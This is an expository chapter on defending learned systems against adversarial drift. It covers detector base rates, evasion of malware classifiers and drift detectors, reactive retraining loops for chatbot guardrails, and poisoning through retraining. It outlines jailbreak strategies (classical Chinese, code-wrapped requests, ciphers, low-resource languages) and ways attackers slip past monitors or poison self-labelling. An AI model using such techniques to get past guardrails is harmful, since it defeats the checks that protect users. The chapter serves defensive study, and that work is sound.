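When attacks are rare, even a good detector is mostly wrong when it raises an alarm, like the anomaly alarm on the company's mail. Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are real. For a detector that catches 95 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm for 1 percent of harmless inputs, when one input in 10,000 is an attack, the share is

0.95 × 0.0001 / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0094

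or just under 1 percent.

Even with a detector that caught every attack, less than 1 percent of alarms would still be real. For half its alarms to be real, the original detector would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,500, roughly the attack rate itself. Conformal evaluation with a threshold of 0.05 rejects far more ordinary inputs than that, about 5 percent by design. At this attack rate, at most one rejection in 500 would be an attack.

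False alarms are less of a problem in malware detection. About one app in ten in Herzog and colleagues' main dataset is malicious, and at that rate 91 percent of the example detector's alarms would be correct. Testing on a dataset with many attacks can therefore make a detector look far more useful than it would be in ordinary traffic. Defenders rarely know the true attack rate, and attackers can change it at any time.

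### Tramèr's reduction

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that recognising an altered input has only a limited advantage over classifying it correctly, even though a defender who recognises one need only refuse to answer.

Robustness can be defined using any measure of distance between inputs, such as the number of words replaced for a spam filter. A detector is robust at distance ε for an input x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either gives the right label or rejects. A classifier cannot reject, so to be robust it must label x and all of these versions correctly. Tramèr shows how to turn a detector that is robust at ε into a classifier that is robust at ε/2.

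Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. The new classifier runs the detector on x̂ and, if the detector gives a label, uses it. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and uses the detector's label for that input.

The search must find an input that the detector accepts, because the detector accepts the original x, which lies within ε/2 of x̂. Any input the search finds is also within ε/2 of x̂, so it is at most ε away from x. Within that distance, the detector either rejects an input or labels it correctly. It accepted this one, so the label is correct. By the same argument, a detector that withstands the replacement of ten words would yield a classifier that withstands the replacement of five.

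The search is far too slow for a real neural network, so nobody would build this classifier, but it is useful for checking claims about detectors. The construction needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data, rather than of computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. If a detector's reported results imply a classifier far better than any in existence, either the detector is a breakthrough that its inventors haven't recognized or their tests were too weak.

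Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied such a classifier. One had a claimed accuracy of 75 percent on small colour photographs against changes of size 2.9, counting rejected attacks as correct. This implies a classifier with 75 percent accuracy against changes of size 1.45, while the best existing classifier reached 30 percent. Another was said to withstand changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance from one digit to the nearest example of a different digit. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks that ignored the detector, and other researchers later broke several of them.

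For defenses with mathematically proven robustness, the reported results closely match the theory. The best certified classifier that Tramèr considered had 39 percent accuracy against pixel changes of up to 4/255 of the brightness range, and a certified detector had 37 percent against changes up to twice that size.

The suspicious claims could still be true despite this result, since extra computing might one day make classifiers robust. Detection also still has a benefit, because a detector may cope with changes twice as large as a classifier can. The theorem applies only where the size of a change behaves like a distance. Tramèr notes that the usual measure for stickers placed on an object, the number of neighbouring pixels they cover, does not behave this way. The theorem also does not cover clues outside the input, such as the sender's earlier attempts.

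### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate

An attack can make a model both wrong and more confident. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) applied three standard attacks to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. On most of the 16 datasets, all three lowered the model's uncertainty along with its accuracy. A rule that rejects uncertain predictions would often have accepted the attacked images more readily than the originals.

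Some attacks target a model's uncertainty estimates. Bayesian neural networks keep a range of plausible parameter values instead of a single set, so their predictions vary more when data are scarce. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) used this uncertainty to separate handwritten digits, which were familiar to the network, from unfamiliar letters. Altering the images raised the uncertainty for digits and lowered it for letters. Lowering it was harder, but the strongest alterations almost eliminated the difference in uncertainty between the two groups.

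An attacker may want to raise a model's uncertainty. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) describes alterations that leave the model's answer correct but its confidence low. Each altered input is harmless by itself, but a system that rejects low-confidence inputs sends it to a person for review. If analysts can examine 80 cases a day, a few hundred of these inputs would occupy them for most of a week, and real attacks would have to wait or pass unexamined.

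*Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) shows that an attacker can also raise or lower a Bayesian model's uncertainty by deleting or duplicating selected training examples. The demonstration used a simple model with artificial data, but it is still a reason not to treat low uncertainty as evidence that the training data are sound.

### Evading a classifier and its drift detector together

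In practice, an attacker often has to get past both a classifier and a drift detector. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested this with the drift detectors Transcendent and CADE. The classifier labels each program as malicious or harmless, and the drift detector ranks a month's programs by strangeness. Analysts examine the 500 strangest and block any malware they find. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the malware harmless and the detector leaves it out of the 500.

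The researchers used one dataset of Windows programs and one of Android apps. The 500 made up 8 percent of the month's Windows programs and 12 percent of the month's Android apps. The simulated attacker knew a tenth of the defender's original training data, had no access to the defender's models, and practised on substitute models. The attacker could add to a program's measured features but not reduce them, because the malware had to keep working. Only 17 of a Windows program's 2,381 features could change.

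These limits did little to protect the classifier on its own. On Windows malware, an attack using changes designed on a substitute classifier fooled the target classifier in 78 percent of cases with the smallest changes tested and in 100 percent with the largest. On Android malware, the range was 72 to 99 percent.

With CADE, the attacker's combined success rate fell as the changes to a program grew. CADE compresses each program into a short list of numbers, arranged so that harmless programs cluster together, and measures how far a new program lies from the centre of each class. Large changes produced combinations of features that the training data did not contain, and CADE placed these programs far from the harmless cluster.

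Transcendent measured distance from a decision boundary instead. Malware that an attacker had pushed far onto the harmless side could look like a very typical harmless program, however odd it was in other ways. An uncertainty signal that depends on what the classifier has learned is likely to fail when the classifier does. On Windows malware, attacks succeeded much more often when Transcendent used the internal representation of an ordinary classifier than when it used one like CADE's.

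Yang and colleagues also tried poisoning. The attacker contributed harmless, correctly labelled programs that carried a particular pattern, so that the retrained models would learn to associate the pattern with harmless programs. With as few as 100 of them, the Windows classifier mistook 87 to 100 percent of malware carrying the pattern for harmless programs. Planting more could weaken the attack on detectors built on CADE's kind of compression, because the compressing network has to keep the planted programs distinguishable from one another and ran out of room near the centre of the harmless programs. In one configuration, programs with the pattern were twice as far from that centre when the attacker planted 1,000 samples instead of 100. A larger network did not show this effect on the same data.

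The results are only partly encouraging for defenders, because the attacker designed each change against a substitute classifier or a substitute detector, never both together. An adaptive attacker would surely target both. The poisoning tests, however, favored the attacker, because every new program in the retraining data was planted.

### Attack or changed world

Even a reliable alarm may not show whether a strange input is an attack or something new and innocent, a question Evtimov and colleagues raised. Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, propose a system that checks each file by conformal evaluation and each week's files by drift tests. Its alarms flag a file or a week for review but don't identify the cause, and the proposed tests exclude attackers who adapt to the system.

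In favourable conditions, statistical tests can distinguish attacks from natural drift. *USAD* (2026) compares batches of 50 images with 100 reference images. In its experiment, the natural drift came from a newer collection of photographs for the same recognition task, and the attack altered pixels by up to 4/255. One test flagged every attacked batch, but also about 8 percent of the harmless new ones. When the threshold was adjusted to reduce those false alarms to 1 percent, the test still caught almost all the attacks.

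The new photographs differed only slightly from the old ones, and attacked batches consisted entirely of attacks. These conditions may be rare in practice. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, only about one in every 200 batches of 50 images contains one, nearly always alongside 49 ordinary images. An attacker can also wait for a genuine change, such as the Christmas rush, and act while the defender already expects strange inputs.

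An attacker's behaviour may be more revealing than the inputs. Evtimov and colleagues attacked their own organisation's systems with full knowledge of the software and models, but seldom succeeded at the first attempt. A run of near misses from one account is therefore better evidence of an attack than a single odd message. They also found that objects designed to fool a camera system tended to work in some video frames but not others, and they suggest using this inconsistency as a warning sign.

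*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* stresses that adversarial drift also depends on the model in use. A defender can therefore look at which inputs are changing. A shift concentrated among messages that the filter only just accepts is more suspicious than one spread evenly over all mail, especially if it moves again soon after each filter update. This evidence takes weeks to collect, though, and some attackers leave very little of it. An attacker who practises on substitute models, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments, may send the defender nothing until the attack is ready.

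## Reactive measures: learning from attacks that have happened

A reactive defence works as a loop. Someone notices an attack, analysts label examples of it, and engineers repair the model or put a filter in front of it, test the result and deploy it. The attack keeps working until the last of these steps. If it succeeds λ times a day and does harm h each time, the loss before the repair is

L = λ · h · (t_notice + t_fix)

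where t_notice is the number of days until somebody notices the attack, and t_fix is the number of days from then until the repaired model is in use.

Suppose a new wording gets 40 spam messages a day past the company's filter. It takes 10 days for anyone to recognise the pattern and 4 more to label examples, then retrain, test and deploy the filter. By then 40 × 14 = 560 messages have got through. If each one wastes five minutes of an employee's time, the company has lost about 47 hours of work.

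Most of the delay in this example comes before the engineers start the repair, so noticing the attack sooner helps more than retraining faster. Cutting the repair time from four days to one would reduce the total from 560 to 440, while halving the time to notice would reduce it to 360.

The calculation assumes that the attack rate stays constant, but a trick that works tends to spread. If 10 messages get through on the first day and the number rises by 10 every day, 1,050 get through over the 14 days, 500 of them during the four days of repair. The calculation also assumes that the repair works completely. If it stops only 90 percent of the attacks, 4 messages a day still get through, adding another 560 over 140 days.

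### The loop in a commercial product

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the loop works at Sangfor, a Chinese security company that sells a guardrail for chatbots. A guardrail is a separate model that screens a chatbot's inputs and outputs and blocks whatever it classifies as harmful. Sangfor's staff used to update theirs by hand, which took 40 to 90 hours per threat and limited them to three or four new threats a month.

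Since April 2026, software has done most of this work. When an attack gets past the guardrail, Sangfor's security team confirms it, describes it and collects at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then write 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless, in about five hours. The harmless half is needed because some of the attacks were jailbreaks in classical Chinese, and a guardrail trained only on those would learn to block all classical Chinese. Checking and selecting the examples takes about three hours, and retraining takes about six. The whole process takes 16 hours, or 24 when the retrained model needs another stage of training.

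In two months, 15 threats needed a response, and the system dealt with 14 of them. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The models that write the examples were weak in that language too, and after two failed attempts the security team took over.

These times start when the team confirms a threat, so they measure t_fix and leave out t_notice. Sangfor learns of new threats from customers, its own testers, recent research and security forums. A program also searches for groups of conversations that differ from the training data, but it alerts the team only when a group reaches 30 conversations. An attack that happens 40 times a day could reach that number within a day, while one that happens once a week would need about seven months.

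### Why repairing a model differs from patching a program

When a program has a security flaw, a programmer can often find the faulty lines, change them and work out which inputs the change affects. If the program doesn't check password length, adding the check deals with every overlong password. A model has no faulty line to change, because its answer to one email depends on parameters that also affect its answers to other emails. Engineers have to retrain it and then run tests to find out what else has changed.

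*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measured this side effect on a small guardrail that learned to block ten kinds of jailbreak. When the researchers retrained all of its parameters, it blocked every test jailbreak, but its F1 on ordinary prompts was only 80 percent. When they kept the original parameters fixed and trained a small number of additional ones, it blocked 99 percent of the jailbreaks on average and had an F1 of 85 percent on ordinary prompts.

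Old weaknesses can also return, because training on new examples may undo what a model learned from earlier ones. Sangfor avoids this by starting each round from the same base model and training it on the examples from every threat so far. The guardrail's F1 on classical Chinese jailbreaks, the first threat in the study, stayed above 95 percent through five later rounds. The drawback is that the training set grows with every threat.

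Sangfor also tests for side effects before it deploys a new version. The version must reach an F1 of 95 percent on the new threat, and its F1 on any earlier threat may not fall by more than 5 points. Because Sangfor compares each version only with the previous one, small losses could add up without breaking the rule, although this did not happen in the six rounds that Ming and colleagues report.

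No such rule can cover attacks that nobody has seen. After Sangfor trained the guardrail to recognise false claims about territory, its F1 on a published jailbreak method outside its training data fell from 78 to 71 percent. In a later round, an extra stage of training improved its F1 on every threat it had already learned, but lowered it from 73 to 69 percent on the threat it would face next. Each score recovered once Sangfor trained the guardrail on that kind of attack.

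A repair may also stop one attack but not others like it. This happens in ordinary software too. *P2Patch* (2026) tested automatically generated program repairs, and in 41 percent of runs a repair stopped the known attack but a later attack exploited the same flaw. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents took turns attacking and repairing software, and the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one of these rounds, the repair stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the new code and found a way around it.

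Repairing a model therefore differs from repairing software in degree. A programmer can at least trace why a repair was too narrow, while engineers who repair a model mostly have to give it more examples and hope it learns what those examples have in common.

### Rapid Response: learning from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a defence can learn from a handful of jailbreaks. They used six attack strategies, including one that hides the harmful request in a programming exercise and another that writes it in code. They gave the defences a few successful examples of each strategy, and in some tests only one. A language model then analysed how each example worked and generated up to 1,000 variants per strategy that applied the same trick to other harmful requests.

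The researchers compared five ways of using this material to protect three language models, including GPT-4o. The best method was to further train an existing filter for user prompts on the variants and on harmless prompts. In another method, a language model wrote text patterns, and the system blocked any prompt that matched one.

Some of the test attacks made new harmful requests using the same strategies the defences had seen. After one example of each strategy, the retrained filter cut the success rate of these attacks by 99.6 percent. The other test attacks altered the strategies, for instance by replacing a simple letter-shifting cipher with Morse code, and the filter cut their success rate by 93.6 percent. Text patterns reduced the success of the familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but lost much more of their effect on the altered attacks than the filter did.

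Much of the benefit came from the generated variants. When the researchers trained the filter on repeated copies of the single observed example, 12 percent of attacks succeeded, averaged over both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3 percent when they used the full set of variants. Using a better model to write the variants helped less consistently, although variants from the strongest model led to about 40 percent fewer successful attacks than those from the weakest.

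Some variants were faulty. One was meant to be a request for bomb-making instructions but was instead a question about how to build a household device that would warn the neighbours in an emergency. A filter trained to treat such requests as attacks may start to block harmless questions. All five methods increased refusals of harmless prompts, though the retrained filter did so only slightly. Its result may look slightly better than it should, because its training included other harmless prompts from the same collection.

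These are strong results for the repair step, but the experiment gave the defender the successful attacks, so it did not test whether the defender could detect them. Even the altered attacks used strategies that the defences had examples of, so the 93.6 percent does not apply to a completely new strategy. The attackers also did not adapt to the response. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew how the defence generated its variants might be able to design an attack that evades it.

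### JailbreaksOverTime: ten months of changing attacks

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, studied how well detectors work as jailbreaks change. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, and about 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from a website where people posted and voted on them. The researchers had no record of how often people used each of these jailbreaks, so they simulated it from archived vote counts. About half of the simulated attackers picked jailbreaks in proportion to their votes, and the rest favoured those gaining votes fastest.

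The detector was a language model with three billion parameters, first trained on one month of human-labelled prompts. Without further training, it missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5 percent nine months later. The researchers then retrained it weekly in two ways. In one, a person labelled every new prompt. In the other, the detector labelled the new prompts itself, and its next version learned from those labels as if they were correct.

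With either method, the retrained detectors caught 99.7 percent of jailbreaks at a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 95.8 percent for the detector without retraining. Self-labelling succeeded because the attacks changed slowly. Each week's jailbreaks were similar enough to earlier ones for the current detector to label nearly all correctly, and training on those labels prepared the next version for slightly different jailbreaks.

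Self-labelling lost its advantage when there were fewer human labels at the start or longer gaps between updates. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks caught at a setting that wrongly flags 0.3 percent of harmless prompts.

| Initial human labels | Retraining | No retraining | Self-labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 96.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| One week | Weekly | 95.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |
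| One week | Monthly | 95.5 | 95.6 | 99.8 |
| One week | Every two months | 95.5 | 95.5 | 99.6 |

With a week of initial labels and two months between updates, self-labelling was no better than leaving the detector unchanged. Retraining weekly on only the half of the prompts the detector was least sure about, to save computation, also brought no improvement. The detector caught 97.8 percent of attacks at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, compared with 98.0 percent without any retraining, a difference small enough to be chance.

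The slow drift that made self-labelling possible may partly reflect how the researchers built the dataset. The 3,000 simulated jailbreaks used only 76 texts, each combined with many harmful requests. The researchers also filled the gaps between archived vote counts with straight lines, which probably made changes in popularity look smoother than they were. They assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or did not try to evade it.

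Piet and colleagues expected self-labelling to fail against completely new attacks, so they built a second system to look for them. This monitor examines only prompts that have already produced a harmful answer. It separates the harmful request from the rest of the prompt, inserts ten other harmful requests in its place and sends the results to a small language model. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the monitor classifies the prompt as a jailbreak, so the classification depends on the prompt's effect and very little on its wording.

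On the ten months of data, the monitor did worse than the retrained detector, catching 95.9 percent of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, with 1 percent false alarms. It did better than the detector on two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak that were absent from the data. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, the monitor caught 51 percent of one kind and 79 percent of the other, while the detector caught 10 and 14 percent.

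Analysts could add what the monitor finds to the detector's training data, which would shorten the time it takes to notice new attacks. The monitor can't prevent a new attack's first success, though, because it needs a harmful answer to work with. It also misses jailbreaks that work for only one request.

### Attacks that nobody notices

If nobody notices an attack, t_notice has no limit. If 5 spam messages a day get through by a method that employees never recognise, the total after a year is 1,825, more than three times the 560 from the larger attack that the company noticed and fixed. Retraining doesn't help, because none of these messages enters the training data labelled as spam.

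The number of reports can also be misleading. Each repair removes attacks that people noticed, so hidden attacks make up a growing share of those that remain. Reports then fall even if attackers succeed as often as before.

AdaptiveGuard, the small guardrail in the test of side effects, addresses this by treating unusual prompts as possible attacks and learning from them automatically. It flagged 95.5 percent of 1,050 jailbreaks, and about 97 percent of its flags were correct. It reached its best performance on five of the ten kinds of jailbreak within two updates. But the harmless prompts in the test were all ordinary. One of the attacks translated harmful requests into Zulu, so the guardrail could learn to block harmless requests from customers who write in Zulu.

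Harmful prompts can also look ordinary. Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on the six threats in their study, and it never raised an alarm for two of them, plain-language misinformation about territory and about physical safety. AdaptiveGuard learned nothing from either. Its F1 on the territorial claims was 19 percent, while Sangfor's guardrail reached 99 percent after the company's security team had confirmed the problem.

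*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) looks for signs of new attacks in the protected language model's internal activity. It compares the activity on each prompt with the activity that known families of jailbreak produce, to detect when prompts start coming from a source that fits none of them. The resulting score doesn't show whether a particular prompt is a successful jailbreak, so a person or another program still has to check.

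### Late and manipulated labels

Noticing an attack is useful only once someone has correctly labelled examples of it. Late labels lengthen t_fix and may describe attacks that are no longer in use. If spammers change their wording every two weeks and labels take three weeks to arrive, each retraining uses wording that the spammers have already dropped.

Many companies get their training labels from outside sources, which an attacker may be able to influence. Developers of malware detectors, for example, often label their training files with the verdicts of commercial antivirus programs. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) shows that small changes to a file can alter those verdicts while barely affecting the learning detector's input. An attacker can use this to get malicious files labeled as harmless in the training data, or harmless software labeled as malicious. Mislabeling harmless software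 could lead a detector to block a competitor's product. The researchers tested the method with 13 antivirus programs and eight learning detectors.

A related weakness of self-labelling is that if the current detector labels a new jailbreak as harmless, the next version is trained on that wrong label. Experiments by Piet and colleagues show that such errors can quickly cancel the benefit of retraining, even when nobody causes them deliberately.

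### Poisoning through retraining

Any system that learns from its users also learns from attackers among them. The best-known example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Microsoft launched it on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it 16 hours later. In that time, some users deliberately fed it racist and sexist messages. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported the apology that Microsoft's head of research published two days after the launch.

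Tay is a less clear case of poisoning than Biggio and Roli's account suggests. Many of its worst posts came from users who told it to repeat their words, and it is not publicly known whether Tay had learned to do this or Microsoft had built it in. Either way, strangers' messages could affect Tay's public posts before anyone at Microsoft had reviewed those messages.

Slower poisoning is harder to detect. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that attackers could lead a chatbot to give biased answers and then rate those answers highly. If the developer trains the chatbot on user ratings, its behaviour could gradually shift without the attackers ever having access to the company's systems. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) studies a similar attack through public voting and ranking, which moves a model away from its genuine users' preferences over many rounds of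 training. A drift detector that compares each week with the one before may miss such a slow change.

Faster retraining shortens the time during which an attack works, but it also lets planted data take effect sooner and leaves less time to inspect it. A company that wants to respond within a day has to decide which checks it has time to run.

### Decoys, human checks and held-back data

A honeypot is a decoy that has no legitimate users, so anyone who contacts it is suspect. A company can put unused email addresses on web pages where people won't see them but spammers' address-collecting programs will. Mail to those addresses is almost certainly spam, so the company can notice and label it without waiting for an employee to report it. However, a honeypot will not receive a message that a fraudster writes for one particular accountant, and an attacker who recognises the decoy can send it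 misleading material. Sethi and colleagues list honeypots among the methods that confuse attackers about a system, but this advantage also disappears once an attacker recognises the decoy.

Defenders can also encourage people to report attacks before criminals use them. Peng and colleagues recommend rewarding people who find and disclose jailbreaks. This works best if they try the same kinds of methods as attackers do.

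Human checks offer some protection against poisoning. Sangfor's security team has to confirm every threat before retraining begins, and Ming and colleagues say they kept this step because it makes the loop harder to poison. That seems plausible, though they don't report testing it with a poisoning attempt. Checking labels is not enough by itself. In the poisoning tests by Yang, Lie and Papernot, the planted programs were harmless and correctly labeled, so an analyst who reviewed them would have approved each one.

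A company can also hold back suspect data until someone has investigated, but if 40 attacks succeed each day, another 80 will succeed during a two-day wait. The most suspicious examples may also be the most useful, because a new kind of attack and a planted example can both look unlike anything in the existing data. If the company discards everything unusual, its filter will learn mainly about attacks it can already recognise.

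Some bad data will get through, so engineers need to be able to undo an update. They can test each new version on a fixed set of examples that outsiders cannot influence, and keep the old version ready. Sangfor starts from the same base model in every round, so its engineers can discard a failed version without carrying its errors into the next. They also have to remove the bad examples, or the next version will learn from them too.

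### When reaction keeps up with drift

Reactive measures cope well with drift when attacks change slowly compared with the time it takes to respond. Suppose spammers switch to a new wording every 30 days, whether or not the old one still works, and the company needs 14 days to notice the change and repair its filter. The filter then stops the current wording on 16 of every 30 days, or 53 percent of the time. If the spammers switch every 14 days, each repair is finished just as the wording changes again, so the filter never stops the current wording.

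A repair that also covers related attacks keeps the filter effective for longer. If it blocks two out of every three new wordings in advance, a wording that works appears only every 90 days on average, and the filter is effective about 84 percent of the time. This is the main reason to train on generated variants as well as the original attacks. The benefit lasts as long as attackers keep to variations on familiar methods, as they mostly did in the 2023 data.

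The harm a single attack can do matters as much as the speed of change. Reaction suits spam because one message does little damage and attackers have to send thousands, which gives the defender many chances to notice. The same may be true of jailbreaks that are useful only over many conversations. Peng and colleagues add that attackers may first try a jailbreak on something minor, such as getting a chatbot to swear, and a developer who is watching could block the method before anyone uses it for something dangerous. Where one harmful answer could cause substantial damage, they think rapid response alone may be inadequate.

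## The argument that reacting can do as well as preventing

In 2009 Barth and colleagues proved that a defender who reacts in the right way can do almost as well as one who plans ahead. Security specialists often treat reaction as second best because it seems to mean chasing the latest attack. The defender in the proof has a fixed budget and shifts a little of it after each attack, based on all past attacks. Over a long series of attacks, this works nearly as well as the best fixed division of the same budget, even one chosen by a planner who knew the whole system.

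The proof concerns company networks and does not deal specifically with machine learning. Whether it also applies to a spam filter or a chatbot depends on how well they meet its premises, and learned systems meet some of them poorly.

### Routes, budget and costs

The model represents a system as a graph. Each point is a state, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each edge is a step the attacker can take from one state to another. An attack is a path through the graph. For example, an attacker might take over a public web server and then use its connection to the company's database to steal credit card numbers. Each state has a value to the attacker, and the payoff of an attack is the total value of the states on its path.

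The defender divides a budget B among the edges, giving d(e) to edge e. An attack a then costs the attacker

cost(a, d) = Σ d(e) / w(e), summed over the edges in a

where w(e) is the edge's attack surface, a measure of how hard it is to defend. Barth and colleagues compare this to blocking a hallway with bricks, since a wider hallway needs more bricks for a wall of the same height. The attacker's profit is the payoff minus the cost, and the return on attack is the payoff divided by the cost. The defender tries to keep both low, so that attackers find something else to do.

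In each round, the defender divides the budget, the attacker sees the division and chooses an attack, and the defender then learns which path the attacker took but not what the attacker gained. The guarantee holds for any sequence of attacks, even if the attacker isn't rational.

### The update rule in a small case

After each attack, the rule multiplies the weight of every edge on the attacker's path by (1/β)^(1/w(e)), where β is between 0 and 1 and a smaller β makes the reaction stronger. It then divides the budget among the edges in proportion to their weights.

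Suppose spammers can get past the company's filter either by rewording their messages (route A) or by putting the text into images (route B). Both routes have an attack surface of 1 and start with equal weights. With β = 2/3, each attack multiplies the weight of the route it uses by 1.5. The table shows four attacks against a budget of 1.

| Attack | Route | A's share before | Attacker's cost | A's share after |
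|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 50% | 0.50 | 60% |
| 2 | A | 60% | 0.60 | 69% |
| 3 | B | 69% | 0.31 | 60% |
| 4 | A | 60% | 0.60 | 69% |

After the first attack the weights are 1.5 and 1, so A receives 1.5/2.5, or 60 percent. A second attack on A raises its weight to 2.25 and its share to 69 percent. The attack on B raises B's weight to 1.5, which brings A back to 60 percent. The final division depends only on how many more attacks have used A than B, not on the order of the attacks.

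The four attacks cost the spammers 2.01 in total. A permanent equal split would have cost them 2, and putting everything on A would have cost them 3, so the defender has gained almost nothing from reacting so far. But if three in four attacks continue to use A, A's share approaches 100 percent and the average cost per attack approaches 0.75, the same as under the best fixed division.

The example also shows why a defender shouldn't overreact. With β close to zero, nearly the whole budget moves to whichever route has had more attacks, even if the difference is only one attack. Spammers who alternate between A and B then pay 0.5 for each attack on A and almost nothing for each attack on B. They pay about 0.25 per attack on average, compared with 0.45 under the gradual rule.

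Barth and colleagues set 1/β = 1 + √(2 log|E| / T), where |E| is the number of edges and T the number of rounds. With two routes, this factor is about 1.5 for a game of five or six attacks and about 1.12 for a game of 100. They also give a version for a defender who knows neither the routes nor the number of rounds. This defender spends nothing on a route until someone attacks it, and adjusts β as attacks accumulate.

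### The bound, and why it holds

For this second version, Barth and colleagues state that the attacker's average profit exceeds the average profit against any fixed division by at most

B · √(log|E| / 2T) + B · (log|E| + m) / T

where m is the average of 1/w(e) over all edges. Both terms shrink towards zero as the number of attacks grows.

The two spam routes illustrate the idea behind the proof. The payoffs don't depend on how the defender divides the budget, so only the attacker's costs need comparing. Each attack multiplies the total of the weights by 1 + 0.5p, where p is the share of the budget on the attacked route and therefore also the attacker's cost. If the spammers keep finding low-cost routes, the total grows slowly. But the total is always at least the weight of the most attacked route, which is 1.5ⁿ after n attacks on it. Spammers therefore can't use one route many times without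 incurring a substantial total cost.

The same argument with the recommended β limits the average shortfall in the attacker's cost to √(2 log 2 / T) of the budget, which is 12 percent after 100 attacks and 1.2 percent after 10,000. The number of routes has little effect because the limit depends on its logarithm. A thousand routes need only about ten times as many attacks as two to reach the same limit.

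This limit is larger than the published one, whose first term is too small by up to a factor of two. For example, if the defender tunes β for 200 attacks, and the spammers alternate between the routes 150 times and then use A 50 times, the shortfall averages 5.1 percent of the budget. The published formula for a defender who knows both routes allows only 4.5 percent. The main conclusion still holds, because the gap still shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

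For the general case, Barth and colleagues rely on a theorem by Freund and Schapire about repeated games. They then allow for routes that the defender discovers only through attacks. Each such route is undefended only the first time it is attacked, so the total loss from these first attacks is at most B · m however long the game lasts.

A second theorem covers the return on attack. The attacker's return against the reactive defender is at most 1 + α times the return against the best fixed division, provided that

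T ≥ ( (13/√2) · (1 + 1/α) · W )² · log|E|

where W is the sum of the attack surfaces of all edges leaving the starting point. For two routes and α = 0.1, this comes to about 28,000 attacks, and for ten routes to about 2.4 million. These numbers are sufficient but far from necessary. With two known routes, the limit derived above shows that 700 attacks are enough.

Some gap is unavoidable. Suppose the spammers toss a coin before each attack to choose between A and B. No defender can then make an attack cost them more than half the budget on average. Afterwards, one route will usually have had more attacks than the other, by a number proportional to √T. A planner who had happened to put the whole budget on that route would have done better by an amount also proportional to √T.

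### Learning what attackers want

A planner has to estimate which targets attackers value, but a reactive defender does not. Barth and colleagues describe a system with many equally exposed targets, only one of which is worth anything to the attacker. A planner who doesn't know which one has little choice but to divide the budget equally. With ten targets, attacking the valuable one then costs a tenth of what it would if the planner had known which it was. The reactive defender soon finds the valuable target because the attacks keep going there.

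Planners can also misjudge how attackers weigh gains against costs. In another example, one target is worth 10 to the attacker, another is worth 1, and the defender has a budget of 9. If the attacker cares about profit, the best plan is to spend all 9 on the valuable target, so that attacking either target yields a profit of 1. But if the attacker cares about return on attack, this plan fails badly, because the undefended target costs nothing to attack and so offers an infinite return. A reactive defender follows the same rule whether the attacker cares about profit or return.

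Real attackers may also overlook weaknesses that the defender knows about. If testers find five equally serious flaws in a program, a preventive defender would spend equally on all five. A reactive defender may see attackers exploit only one and can concentrate on that.

These advantages hold against a particular kind of prevention, in which a planner divides a budget once among existing routes. In the model, more spending on a route always makes an attack more expensive but never closes the route. Barth and colleagues defend this as a manager's view, in which many small repairs add up to a smooth rise in the attacker's cost. The model leaves out preventive measures that remove a route altogether. If the company stopped its filter from accepting images, route B would disappear, which no division of the original budget could achieve. The theorem therefore compares two ways of allocating effort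 and can't show that reacting is as good as a better design.

### The premises, applied to learned systems

The rule depends on the defender detecting every attack. Suppose spammers alternate between A and B, but employees never recognise the image spam. After three attacks on each route, the defender has counted three on A and none on B, so the defender gives A 77 percent of the budget. An attack on B now costs the spammers 0.23, compared with 0.5 if the defender had never reacted. Undetected attacks thus lead the defender to take protection away from the routes they use. This is a serious problem for learned systems, whose wrong answers often look like ordinary output. AdaptiveGuard, for example, never raised an alarm for two of the six threats in Sangfor's tests.

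False reports do similar damage. The guarantee covers real attacks meant as distractions, since the attacker pays for each one and the defender's total includes those payments, but it doesn't cover invented attacks. A spammer with an account at the company could report dozens of harmless messages as reworded spam and draw the budget towards A at hardly any cost.

Barth and colleagues also assume that the defender can survive a number of attacks, as a company can usually survive the theft of some credit card numbers. They acknowledge that reaction is unsuited to catastrophic attacks, after which there may be no next round. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, argue that nearly all learning theory has the same limitation. The usual guarantee is that the average loss per round tends to zero, which still allows any number of serious mistakes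 in total. If each decision carries a 0.1 percent chance of irreparable harm, the average loss is low, but the chance of getting through 1,000 decisions unharmed is only 37 percent.

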